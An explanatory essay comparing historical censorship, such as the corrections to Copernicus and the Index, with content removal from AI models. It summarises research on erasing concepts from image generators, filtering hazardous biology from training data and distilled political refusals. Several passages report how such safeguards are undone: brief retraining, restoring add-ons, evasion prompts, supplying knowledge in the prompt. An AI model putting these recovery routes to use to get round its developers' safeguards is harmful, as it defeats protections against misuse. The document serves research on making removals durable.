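A company that runs a generative model on its own servers has even more control than an e-book seller, because users never hold a copy. When OpenAI stopped Sora from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., it did not have to ask users to install anything. Developers of open-weight models, like the Soviet publisher, can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but they cannot change the weights people have already downloaded.

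### Models trained on a censored encyclopedia

Censorship can affect training data long before a developer applies a filter. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since May 2015. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publication. It has no article on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the site returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one.

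By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. China's block on Wikipedia had reduced its readership, and even contributors outside mainland China wrote less because they had fewer readers. Researchers who needed a lot of Chinese text therefore had good reason to use the censored encyclopedia, much as printers did with the Basel Talmud.

Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word embeddings that other researchers had produced with the same algorithm, one from each encyclopedia. They measured how much closer a word such as "democracy" is to positive words than to negative ones, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose "democracy" has a cosine of 0.5 with "stability" and 0.2 with "chaos" in one set. The difference is 0.3, so the word is closer to "stability". If the cosines in the other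 set are 0.3 and 0.4, the difference is −0.1, and the word is closer to "chaos". Yang and Roberts averaged over many such words.

Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike's embeddings to present democratic ideas more negatively and the Communist Party more positively. The two sets of embeddings did differ significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. Yang and Roberts then trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same headlines and differed only in their embeddings, but gave significantly different answers for headlines about elections, freedom and political figures. A developer anywhere who downloaded the Baidu embeddings to sort headlines would have brought these differences into their own program.

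This directly measures how the choice of source text affects a later program. It's less clear how much of the difference comes from censorship, since the two encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them. The embeddings are also much simpler than current language models.

### Base models and distillation

Most developers who want a specialised model start by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model. Anything missing from the base model will probably be missing from theirs too, unless their own training puts it back. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was much less able to depict nudity than earlier versions, so an artist who fine-tuned it to draw anatomy would have started at a disadvantage. Many users kept building on version 1.5 instead, just as Jewish buyers looked for uncensored Talmuds, but users can do this only while someone still supplies the older model.

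Distillation can spread a removal further, even to a model with a different base. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher refuses certain questions, the student learns to refuse them, and if the teacher leaves out an event, the student's training examples leave it out too. How much passes on depends on what the developer asks the teacher, since questions only about algebra will produce few political refusals.

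Chinese models offer a good test because China's standard for generative AI is meant for services inside China, while people around the world download open-weight Chinese models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with six smaller models distilled from it. Four started from versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Meta's Llama. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and includes an example of a refusal from one of them. The response identified the model as DeepSeek-R1 and referred the user to "the official documentation".

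That refusal shows that a distilled model can avoid a sensitive question while identifying itself as its teacher. It does not show how often this happens or whether distillation was the cause, since a Qwen model might have refused before DeepSeek trained it. To measure the effect of distillation, a researcher would have to give the same prompts to each base model. If a Llama model refused 1 per cent of them before distillation and 11 per cent afterwards, distillation would have added 10 percentage points. If a Qwen model went from 8 to 11 per cent, distillation would have added only 3, and most of the refusals would have come from the base model.

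A later study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), covers the original models. It asked models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English and scored their answers out of ten in each language. All six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 did best, with 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 in both. R1's score in English means that it gave the same kind of answers to people who were probably outside China.

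The study also found the Chinese government's position in the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer. In one case R1 wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Developers often distil a teacher model's reasoning along with its answers, so a student model could plausibly learn to reason from this principle as well as repeat the conclusion. However, the study tested no distilled models, and ten questions in each language are too few to measure small differences between models.

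### Erasure add-ons

Some erasure methods produce a small separate file of changes to a model's weights. Other people can download this file and apply it to their own models, usually ones built on the same base model, so an erasure made for one model can spread to hundreds.

The arithmetic shows why the result may be imperfect. In the notation of Unified Concept Editing, suppose the editor wants the original table W₀ to turn c, the embedding of "Van Gogh", into v, the output for "art". The add-on is a table of changes D, chosen so that:

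(W₀ + D)c = v, and therefore Dc = v − W₀c

Now somebody adds D to a fine-tuned model whose table is W₁. The output becomes:

(W₁ + D)c = v + (W₁ − W₀)c

The last term is whatever fine-tuning changed in the model's handling of Van Gogh. If the new owner trained the model on photographs of cars, this term is probably small and the erasure works almost as well as before. But the term may be large if the owner used nineteenth-century paintings, and some of the style may remain.

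The add-on also includes its maker's decisions about which neighbouring concepts to protect. Someone who wrote a nudity add-on for a general image service may have protected "woman" and "beach" but never thought of "mastectomy scar". If a hospital added the same file to a model for medical illustrations, the model could lose the ability to produce images the hospital needs. Before installing an add-on, the hospital would need to see the lists of erased and protected concepts and test the combined model on the subjects it illustrates.

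## How removed content survives and returns

In 1616 the Inquisition suspended Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* pending corrections, which Rome announced four years later. They affected ten places in a book of 400 pages. Historians have a better count of how many owners obeyed this order than they have for any other of its kind, because the astronomer Owen Gingerich spent thirty years tracking down the surviving copies.

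### The ten corrections to Copernicus

The Inquisition decided not to ban Copernicus's book outright because astronomers might need its observations to adjust the calendar, according to the announcement of Gingerich's census carried by SpaceNews. *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* (Kelly, 2026) describes the result as a light correction that left people free to read the book.

The corrections turned the Earth's motion from a fact into a supposition. In a copy of the 1566 edition at the University of Rochester, whoever made the corrections deleted a passage in the preface where Copernicus scorns critics who twist Scripture, and added the word "hypothesis" to the title of a chapter on the Earth's three motions. In another chapter, Copernicus had called the question of the Earth's place unsolved. In the corrected sentence, the answer doesn't matter as long as the calculations match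 what people see in the sky. Under the Church's older bans on Protestant authors, somebody also pasted over two names on the title page and cut out an entire treatise by Copernicus's Lutheran pupil Rheticus, which the 1566 edition had reprinted.

Gingerich examined 277 copies of the first edition of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* and 324 of the second. About 60 per cent of the copies in Italy at the time of the decree had the corrections, but virtually none of the copies elsewhere did. He concluded that the rest of Europe saw the matter as a local dispute. Tomczak's *Censored Copernicus* describes one exception, a copy from a Jesuit college that is now in Poznań. It has every correction, and a note on the title page records that the book is therefore permitted.

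Galileo struck out the condemned words in his own copy with a thin line that left them legible, which Tomczak calls "simulated censorship". Other owners did the same. A review of Gingerich's work in the London Review of Books notes that very few blotted out the passages thoroughly, and that many prelates and cardinals ignored the order. The 60 per cent figure therefore measures how many Italian owners made a show of obeying. The share of copies in which the original words were no longer legible must have been much smaller.

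### What a census of surviving copies can show

The 601 copies are about half of the two press runs, and nobody knows what happened to the condemned passages in the other half. Suppose 100 copies were in Italy in 1620, and 50 survive, 30 of them with corrections. The true correction rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if owners corrected none of the 50 lost copies, to 80 per cent, if they corrected them all. The Jesuits probably corrected their books more carefully and kept them longer than most private owners, which would make the 60 per cent rate among surviving copies too high. But cardinals with fine libraries also preserved uncorrected copies.

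Books also move, so a copy's present location doesn't show where it was in 1620. The Rochester copy was for sale in London in 1919 and is now in New York State. Gingerich recorded former owners' names and stamps, which help to trace where a copy has been, but many early owners left no name. Deletions are usually undated too, and a later owner could have made them. Smaller surveys can examine such questions more closely. Bruni (2023), in *The book nobody should read*, set out to survey the copies preserved in Rome for evidence of how they spread and who read them.

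Copernicus's book may be a poor guide to the fate of other expurgated works. Gingerich (1981) argues in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* that the book was too imposing to throw away and too technical to wear out from use. A cheap devotional book was more likely to be thrown away or worn out.

The census is better evidence of how owners read their copies than of what they believed, because a line through a passage does not show whether the owner agreed with the censor. Many owners filled the margins with notes, often taken from those of a leading astronomer, so readers were copying technical material by hand from one book to another. They could have copied a deleted sentence in the same way.

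### Three causes of return

Removed text could return because some copies were out of the censors' reach, because people removed it half-heartedly, or because readers could rebuild an idea from what the censors left in.

Most copies of *De revolutionibus* escaped the censors because they were far from Italy, but a high-ranking owner could protect a book even there. Cardinal Gregorio Barbarigo acquired a copy of Galileo's banned *Dialogue*, with notes in Galileo's own hand, and put it in the library of a seminary he had founded in Padua. The first legal reprint in Italy, in 1744, took its text from that copy.

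Readers could rebuild what the censors removed because the ten corrections left the mathematics unchanged. The decree removed the closing words of the chapter with the Sun-centred diagram but kept the diagram. Anyone who accepted the Earth's motion "only as a hypothesis" could still calculate with it. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. If both planets circle the Sun, then at that greatest angle the line from the Earth to Venus is tangent to Venus's orbit, so it makes a right angle with the line from Venus to the Sun. The radius of Venus's orbit is then sin 46°, or about 0.72, times the radius of the Earth's. The older Earth-centred astronomy could not fix such distances without extra assumptions. A reader of a fully corrected copy could therefore discover one of the best reasons for believing that the Earth moves, which the censors had told him to treat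 as a supposition.

All three causes have counterparts in generative models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. An edit that steers a model away from a concept leaves the concept in the model, just as Galileo's thin line left the text beneath it legible. A model can also rebuild missing knowledge from related material in its training data, or use information that a user supplies in the prompt.

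### Erased concepts after further training

Researchers can test how thoroughly a concept was erased by training the model a little more and checking whether the concept comes back. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the two erasure methods described earlier, Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing. They erased ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and French horns, and used an image-recognition program to check for each object in the pictures the model made when prompted for it.

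The program recognised the right object in 74.88 per cent of the original model's pictures and in 0.48 per cent after the model was edited with Erased Stable Diffusion. Liu and Zhang then briefly retrained the edited model in two ways. One raised the score to 76.68 per cent, slightly above the original, and the other to 46.98 per cent. Unified Concept Editing had erased less, leaving a score of 11.24 per cent, which retraining raised to 48.80 or 58.25 per cent, depending on the method. In a trial with one object, either kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

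Artists' styles returned too. Across five painters, the score for how well pictures matched a description of the style fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after Erased Stable Diffusion was applied, and one kind of retraining raised it back to 0.217. The other kind raised the average to 0.666, and Caravaggio's style scored 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original model. A score so far above the original's probably reflects something besides the style.

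Some objects did not fit the averages. The program recognised only 6.75 per cent of the original model's cassette players, so that object could show little loss or recovery. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5 per cent of pictures after Unified Concept Editing was used to erase them, and one kind of retraining reduced this to 15 per cent.

One of the two retraining methods also used example pictures of the erased object, so the model may have learned some of it afresh. To tell how much it recovered and how much it relearned, a researcher would have to give the same training to a model that had never been trained on pictures of French horns. The difference matters for claims about what the weights still contain, but much less to a developer who needs the removal to last.

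Removals can fail even when nobody is trying to undo them. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog, as a pet owner might. When they had used the erasure method Erased Stable Diffusion, the success rate for generating guns on the basic test rose from 2 per cent to 24 per cent after one common type of fine-tuning, and to 6 and 10 per cent after two others. With prompts designed to get around the erasure, it rose from 20 per cent to between 46 and 60 per cent. On a third test, with a different set of such prompts, the rate fell.

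Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention heads, the small units that work side by side within an attention layer. Some heads change little when users fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes. When an erased model is fine-tuned, these stable heads tend to end up closer to their behaviour before the erasure than other heads do, so an erasure stored in them may fade. The new method therefore leaves 30 stable heads untouched and changes other parts of the model. On the basic test, the same fine-tuning that raised the older method's rate to 24 per cent raised the new method's from 0 to only 6 per cent.

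Their comparisons support only part of this explanation. With no heads protected, the new method's rate rose from 0 to 34 per cent, but protecting 30 heads chosen at random, or even the 30 least stable ones, kept it to 4 per cent. Choosing the stable heads helped mainly against the specially designed prompts, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16 per cent, compared with 42 for the random heads and 38 for the least stable. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests about 50 test pictures, so the difference between 4 and 6 per cent may be a single picture. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept when someone deliberately trains it to.

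A concept may remain even in a model that resists every prompt. *VisualErase* tested ten models for Van Gogh's style with six prompt-based tests and a seventh that used no words and worked backwards from pictures. A method called STEREO scored 0 per cent on ordinary prompts and no more than 4 per cent on the six prompt-based tests, but 46 per cent on the seventh. Erased Stable Diffusion scored 60 per cent on the seventh test, not far below the unedited model's 76 per cent.

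Their own method trains the model to turn a half-finished Van Gogh into a realistic picture of the same scene, both with a prompt and without one. It scored 0 per cent on all seven tests and did little harm to other pictures. For Taylor Swift's face, its highest score was 8 per cent. It erased more thoroughly than the other methods they compared, but none of the tests involves retraining the weights, so it's still unclear whether the removal would survive retraining on someone's dog photographs.

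### Greg Rutkowski's style

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name became one of the most popular additions to image prompts in 2022. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 that November, users found that typing his name no longer produced his style. Many assumed that the company had removed his work.

Stability AI probably did not weaken the effect of Rutkowski's name on purpose. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that nobody had filtered artists out of the training data. He attributed the change to the way the new version encoded data, whereas the reduction in nudity did come from filtering. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder. If the old encoder had linked Rutkowski's name to his style and the new one had not, the name would have lost its effect even with all his pictures still in the data. Futurism nevertheless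 presented the change as Stability AI's response to Rutkowski's complaints, but noted that it fell well short of removing his work from training.

In 2023 users began circulating an add-on that restored Rutkowski's style to Stable Diffusion. It worked like the erasure add-ons described earlier but served the opposite purpose. Its makers needed only the public model and some examples of his work, which was all over the web. Rutkowski therefore lost whatever protection version 2.0 had given him, even though Stability AI had done nothing to withdraw it. Even a deliberate removal from version 2.0 could have been reversed in the same way.

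### Hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*

The results are better for knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a study led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. The stricter of its two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Even the more elaborate filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

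The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many answers were easy to guess, and choosing the longest one was right 46 per cent of the time, so the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside this area.

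The filtered models resisted further training on the missing kind of material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. The main comparison method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes unwanted material. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the missing biology to the filtered models.

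Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because they lacked particular facts but could still understand a text that supplied them. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complemented each other, but no combination of them held up when a model was both trained further and given the passages.

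The researchers also added false biology to the training text to try to strengthen the removal. This did not clearly help and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology, possibly because even false documents made them better at guessing. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. The researchers tested another group's models, which were trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found no consistent gain in resistance. They suspect a model can learn rudeness from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents.

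### Later tests of filtering

*Deep Ignorance* covered one subject and one size of model, and its models were less capable than the best of that size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested medical knowledge in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with hiding individual medical tokens, and measured the effect by how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it would need about 7,000 times less when tokens were hidden, but only about 30 times less when documents were removed. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and hiding tokens was ten times more robust to later training than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

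Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text it took to bring a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles. For their largest model, about a billion weights, the figures were:

| What was done to the model | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing medical knowledge after training | 0.15 million |
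| Hiding individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during training | 2.09 million |

The reverse steps multiplied the amount of training text needed to recover the removed content by about 20, though by only 3 in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about one ten-thousandth of the text originally used to train the model.

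These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles just by learning their vocabulary and style, but answering questions requires knowing facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also nearly seven times larger.

The most serious challenge is an estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. It comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their experiments used models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse on viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored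 the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or about 20 hours on one high-end processor. At $4 an hour, that costs just under $80.

*Deep Ignorance* anticipates part of this objection. It acknowledges that a few thousand extra training steps cost little, and expects the difficulty to lie in obtaining good data. The harmless dataset and tests it used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues did not face that obstacle. Their result shows how weak filtering is when the missing material is easy to find, but it is less informative about knowledge that experts would have to collect and check. The cost of recovery did rise with the size of their models, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model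 Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of training data among the field's unsolved problems.

### Knowledge rebuilt from what remains

A model may still learn unwanted material from the little that a careful filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. This was one of their reasons for filtering tokens, since a document filter can remove a quoted phrase only by removing the whole document.

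Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and trained it further using only laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viruses rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of the original gap between it and an unfiltered model, though only 33 per cent on a second set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so some of the filtered model's improvement was probably general skill at the task.

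The filtered model had thus recovered something useful about viruses without any more data on them. Like the astronomer with a corrected Copernicus, it could use permitted material to recover part of what had been removed. Removing that material as well would make recovery harder, but it would also remove knowledge that nobody had objected to.

### Which removals last

A company that hosts its model can use a shallower removal, because users cannot alter the weights or return to an older version unless the company lets them. An erasure that ten minutes of retraining would undo may be good enough if it withstands unusual prompts. The company has to retest the erasure after every round of further training, including any it sells to customers, since a customer training the model on innocent pictures could bring a concept back by accident. It also has to check prompts and answers, because users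 can supply the missing information themselves. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a host could use this ability to add information by training a model without hazardous knowledge and letting only trusted users connect it to a library containing that knowledge.

For an open-weight model, the most durable approach tested so far is to filter the data before training and add reverse steps during training. Circuit breaking can then make the finished model less able to use dangerous passages in a prompt. All of this has to happen before release. Rome ordered its corrections to *De revolutionibus* 77 years after the first edition, when hundreds of copies were already in circulation. A developer who erases something from an already public model has much the same problem, since copies of the original may already be in use.

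How long an early removal lasts depends largely on how hard the missing material is to find. Filtering offers real protection against someone who would need specialists to assemble the right documents, but little against someone who can download the missing protein sequences. It barely protects an illustrator like Rutkowski, because a model can learn his style from a handful of pictures, and he has to show his work to make a living.

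## What wide removal costs

Mistakes made in a removal last as long as the removal does. Some of the loss is immediate, when a filter or an edit takes out innocent material along with its targets. More may follow as writers, publishers and researchers avoid subjects that could get them into trouble. Anyone who has a collection or a model from before and after a removal can measure the immediate loss. The later loss is much harder to measure, because it requires estimating what people would have made if nothing had been removed.

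### Why accurate filters remove so much innocent material

Suppose a collection has a million items and 1,000 of them are targets. A filter catches 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It removes 990 targets and 9,990 other items, so 91 per cent of the 10,980 items it removes are not targets.

Most of the removals are mistakes because the targets are so rare. If 100,000 of the million items were targets, the same filter would remove 99,000 of them and 9,000 other items, so about 8 per cent of its removals would be mistakes. With 1,000 targets, a developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to make half the removals correct. Developers usually do that by making the filter less strict, which lets more targets through.

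How much the loss of the 9,990 items matters depends on what they are about. They are 1 per cent of the collection, and if they were spread evenly across subjects, a model trained on the rest would hardly be worse. But filters tend to repeat the same mistake. If the collection has 4,000 pages about breast cancer and the filter wrongly removes half of them, the model loses half the material it could have learned from on that subject, even though those 2,000 pages are only 0.2 per cent of the collection. The word list used to filter C4 similarly removed 42 per cent of the documents written in African American English.

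### The Pentagon's photographs

In early 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the armed forces until 5 March to take down online material promoting diversity. That week the Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images that the services had marked for removal. They included photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The reporters concluded that some images were listed only because the file contained the word "gay", including pictures of service members with that surname. A photograph of army biologists was apparently listed because its description mentioned recording the gender of fish.

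Word filters often work better when they match only whole words, so that "Essex" no longer counts as "sex". That would not have helped with the Enola Gay, because "Gay" is a whole word. A person would have spotted the mistake immediately, but the deadline left little time to look at the material being removed. An official told the Associated Press that the purge might eventually cover 100,000 images and posts.

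Better software would have fixed only part of the list. The list also included photographs of the first women to complete the Marines' infantry training, and these arguably fell within Hegseth's order. Even a perfectly accurate filter might have removed them, because the category was so broad.

### Fewer people in the training pictures

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had the same problem when they filtered pictures for training. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each picture was unsafe, and dropped everything that scored above 0.1. They therefore excluded even a picture with an estimated 85 per cent chance of being harmless.

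After the release in November 2022, users complained that the model was bad at drawing people. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 and acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training pictures. For part of the additional training, the company raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 so the filter would exclude fewer harmless pictures. Even the earlier, stricter filter had cut the number of explicit images the model produced by only about half in the test by Gandikota and colleagues.

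Version 2.0 changed the text encoder as well as the filter, but the company blamed the filter for the model's trouble depicting people. The company also said the model was better than its predecessor at landscapes, buildings and wildlife.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Filtering can also remove something a developer needs later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues trained language models with about a billion weights on ordinary web text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As expected, the models trained with more 4chan text produced more toxic text. But toxicity also became easier to identify in their internal activity, because it was less mixed with other concepts.

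The researchers used this to correct the models, shifting each model's activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generated text. Corrected models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, and they kept more of their general ability. Results were best when 4chan text made up around a tenth of the training data.

A likely reason is that a model trained on very little toxic text has no distinct direction for toxicity, so a correction also disturbs harmless content. But the models were small, and the benefit depends on someone applying the correction. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and get a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. The finding is also a poor argument for keeping documents about weapons, since filtering seems to work better on specialised facts than on tendencies such as rudeness.

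### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Editing a finished model removes no documents, but it can make the model worse at drawing things that resemble the target. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) erased ten concepts from image generators and measured the damage to concepts at different distances from the target. The damage was far greater for close neighbours than for unrelated concepts chosen at random.

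Many methods, including Unified Concept Editing, redirect the erased name to another concept, and the damage depends partly on which substitute is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested different substitutes with the same erasure method. Substitutes that overlapped with the target did little damage but left some of the target in place. Completely unrelated ones erased the target more thoroughly but did the most damage, both to closely related concepts and to concepts in general. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept in the same category that lacks the target's defining features. An editor erasing corgis, for instance, might choose greyhounds.

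Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, report results for seven methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measure damage with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the features that an image-recognition network finds in them. A higher score means that the edited model's pictures of a concept differ more from the original model's. A second score measures how well pictures match a name, to show whether the target has been erased. This score was 28.5 for Snoopy before any erasure.

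MACE, a method that retrains parts of the model, lowered Snoopy's score to 20.8. Its damage scores were 118 for Mickey Mouse, 112 for SpongeBob and 82 for Pikachu, compared with 66 for a legislator and 43 for a dog. The model apparently stores Snoopy closer to other cartoon characters than to dogs. SPM, which trains small add-on modules, did much less damage, with a score of 33 for Mickey, but it also removed less of Snoopy, whose score fell only to 23.9.

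Thorough erasure does not always cause this much harm. AdaVD alters the signals from the prompt during image generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It lowered Snoopy's score to 20.3, with a damage score of 5.7 for Mickey. CARE, Upman and colleagues' method, did slightly better on both, with 19.4 and 4.4.

CARE's improvement comes from working out which part of the target it can safely remove. Suppose the signal for Snoopy is (1, 1), where the first number stands for cartoon features in general and the second for features that only Snoopy has. Mickey's signal is (2, 0). The older method subtracts whatever lies along Snoopy's direction, which changes Mickey to (1, −1) and costs him half his cartoon features. CARE first looks at a set of concepts to keep and calculates:

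d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t is the target's signal, B is a table of the signals to keep, M is their number, I is the identity matrix and γ sets their weight. If Mickey is the only signal to keep and γ is 0.5, the new direction d is about (0.22, 2), which points almost entirely at what is specific to Snoopy. Subtracting along d leaves Mickey at about (1.98, −0.22).

### Erasing more than one concept

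Erasing more concepts usually causes more damage. The table shows damage scores for three concepts that were not targeted, first after Snoopy alone was erased and then after Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob were all erased.

| Method | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 29.7 → 51.2 | 27.8 → 31.6 | 27.4 → 30.0 |
| MACE | 82.0 → 99.7 | 43.3 → 47.5 | 66.0 → 70.4 |
| SPM | 23.9 → 39.8 | 19.6 → 22.7 | 18.3 → 25.3 |
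| Negative prompting | 52.4 → 64.8 | 67.5 → 65.1 | 55.2 → 59.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 38.7 → 39.4 | 42.0 → 42.3 | 49.1 → 49.9 |
| AdaVD | 5.8 → 6.9 | 2.3 → 2.8 | 6.1 → 7.3 |
| CARE | 4.7 → 6.9 | 2.0 → 2.3 | 5.3 → 5.6 |

Twenty of the 21 damage scores rose with more erasures. With Concept Ablation, which trains the model to replace a concept with a more general one, damage to Pikachu rose by 73 per cent, but damage to dogs rose by only 14 per cent. Damage did not always rise steadily, since MACE damaged all three concepts more after two erasures than after three.

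CARE changed other pictures less partly because its erasure was weaker. With all three characters erased, Mickey's score fell from 26.6 to 19.7 under AdaVD but only to 22.6 under CARE. The comparison is also limited because Upman and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier study, and because a changed picture isn't always a worse one. Three cartoon characters are also too few to predict the effects of a real erasure list, which might have hundreds of entries.

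Many published tests probably understate the damage. Researchers commonly check an edited model on thousands of everyday captions from the COCO collection. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Text Prompts* that most of these captions have little to do with the erased concept, so the tests miss the related concepts most at risk. Their own test looks at harmless things with a similar shape or setting, such as a camera when the target is a gun. A model can lose the ability to draw cameras and still have a good average score on everyday captions.

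### The decline of Italian scholarship

These tests cover only the model's next picture. Economists have used the Index of Prohibited Books to study what removal does over generations. Italy led Europe in scholarship around 1500 and was well behind by 1750. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to estimate how much of this decline the Index caused.

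One study covers scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, nearly 3,000 of whom had published something. It measures each scholar's output by counting editions in today's library catalogues, including posthumous ones, and checks the scholars' names against the lists of banned books. The median for Italian scholars fell from 93 editions in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while in Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137.

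The Church censored only a small share of these scholars, 11 per cent in the earlier period and 5 per cent in the later, but they tended to be the most productive. The median censored author had about 13 times as many editions as the median scholar in the earlier period, and about 6 times as many in the later. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the gap may have shrunk because the best scholars moved to safer subjects or because the Church changed its choice of targets.

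To estimate what would have happened without the Index, they built a model of how ideas pass from one generation to the next. It has two kinds of books, compliant ones and revolutionary ones that the Church would object to. Each generation reads some of the last generation's books, keeps the best ideas of each kind and adds new ones. Every author has one possible book of each kind, and the printer chooses the more valuable. Censorship takes away a fraction β of the revolutionary books that people would otherwise have read. If m is the share of revolutionary authors in one generation, their share in the next is:

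m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

The share of revolutionary authors is squared because, when it is high, revolutionary knowledge is already good and the next generation also has plenty of it to read.

Blasutto and de la Croix had no record of β, so they estimated it along with five other unknowns by finding the values that best reproduced the figures on publications and censored authors. Their estimate was 18 per cent. Starting from a share of 51.5 per cent in 1470–1539, the formula with β at 18 per cent gives 48, 41 and 29 per cent over the next three periods, the last being 1680–1749. With β at zero, the share rises to 53, 56 and 62 per cent. These figures agree with their published results, a fall from 52 to 29 per cent with censorship and a rise to 62 per cent without it.

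They conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749 without censorship. About half of the loss came from scholars having fewer good books to learn from. The other half came from talented people moving into compliant subjects, which are less productive in the model. One possible example is Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics in the seventeenth century and became an authority on Church law. His career fits the theory but doesn't show that he changed subjects because of the Index.

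### How far the estimate depends on assumptions

The 43 per cent refers to the average logarithm of editions per scholar, which is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without it. These averages correspond to about 67 and 400 editions, so in the model a typical scholar would have had six times as many without censorship. The effect is this large even though the Church censored only about one scholar in fourteen, because small losses build up over several generations.

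The result also depends on the model's starting share of revolutionary authors. Without censorship, a share above 50 per cent grows until it reaches 100, and a share below 50 per cent shrinks towards zero. Censorship at 18 per cent raises this tipping point to about 55 per cent. The estimated starting share of 52 per cent lies between the two tipping points, which is why censorship makes so much difference. If the share had started at 48 per cent, it would have dropped to about 35 per cent by the last period even without censorship. The starting share has to be estimated because no catalogue records which authors were revolutionary.

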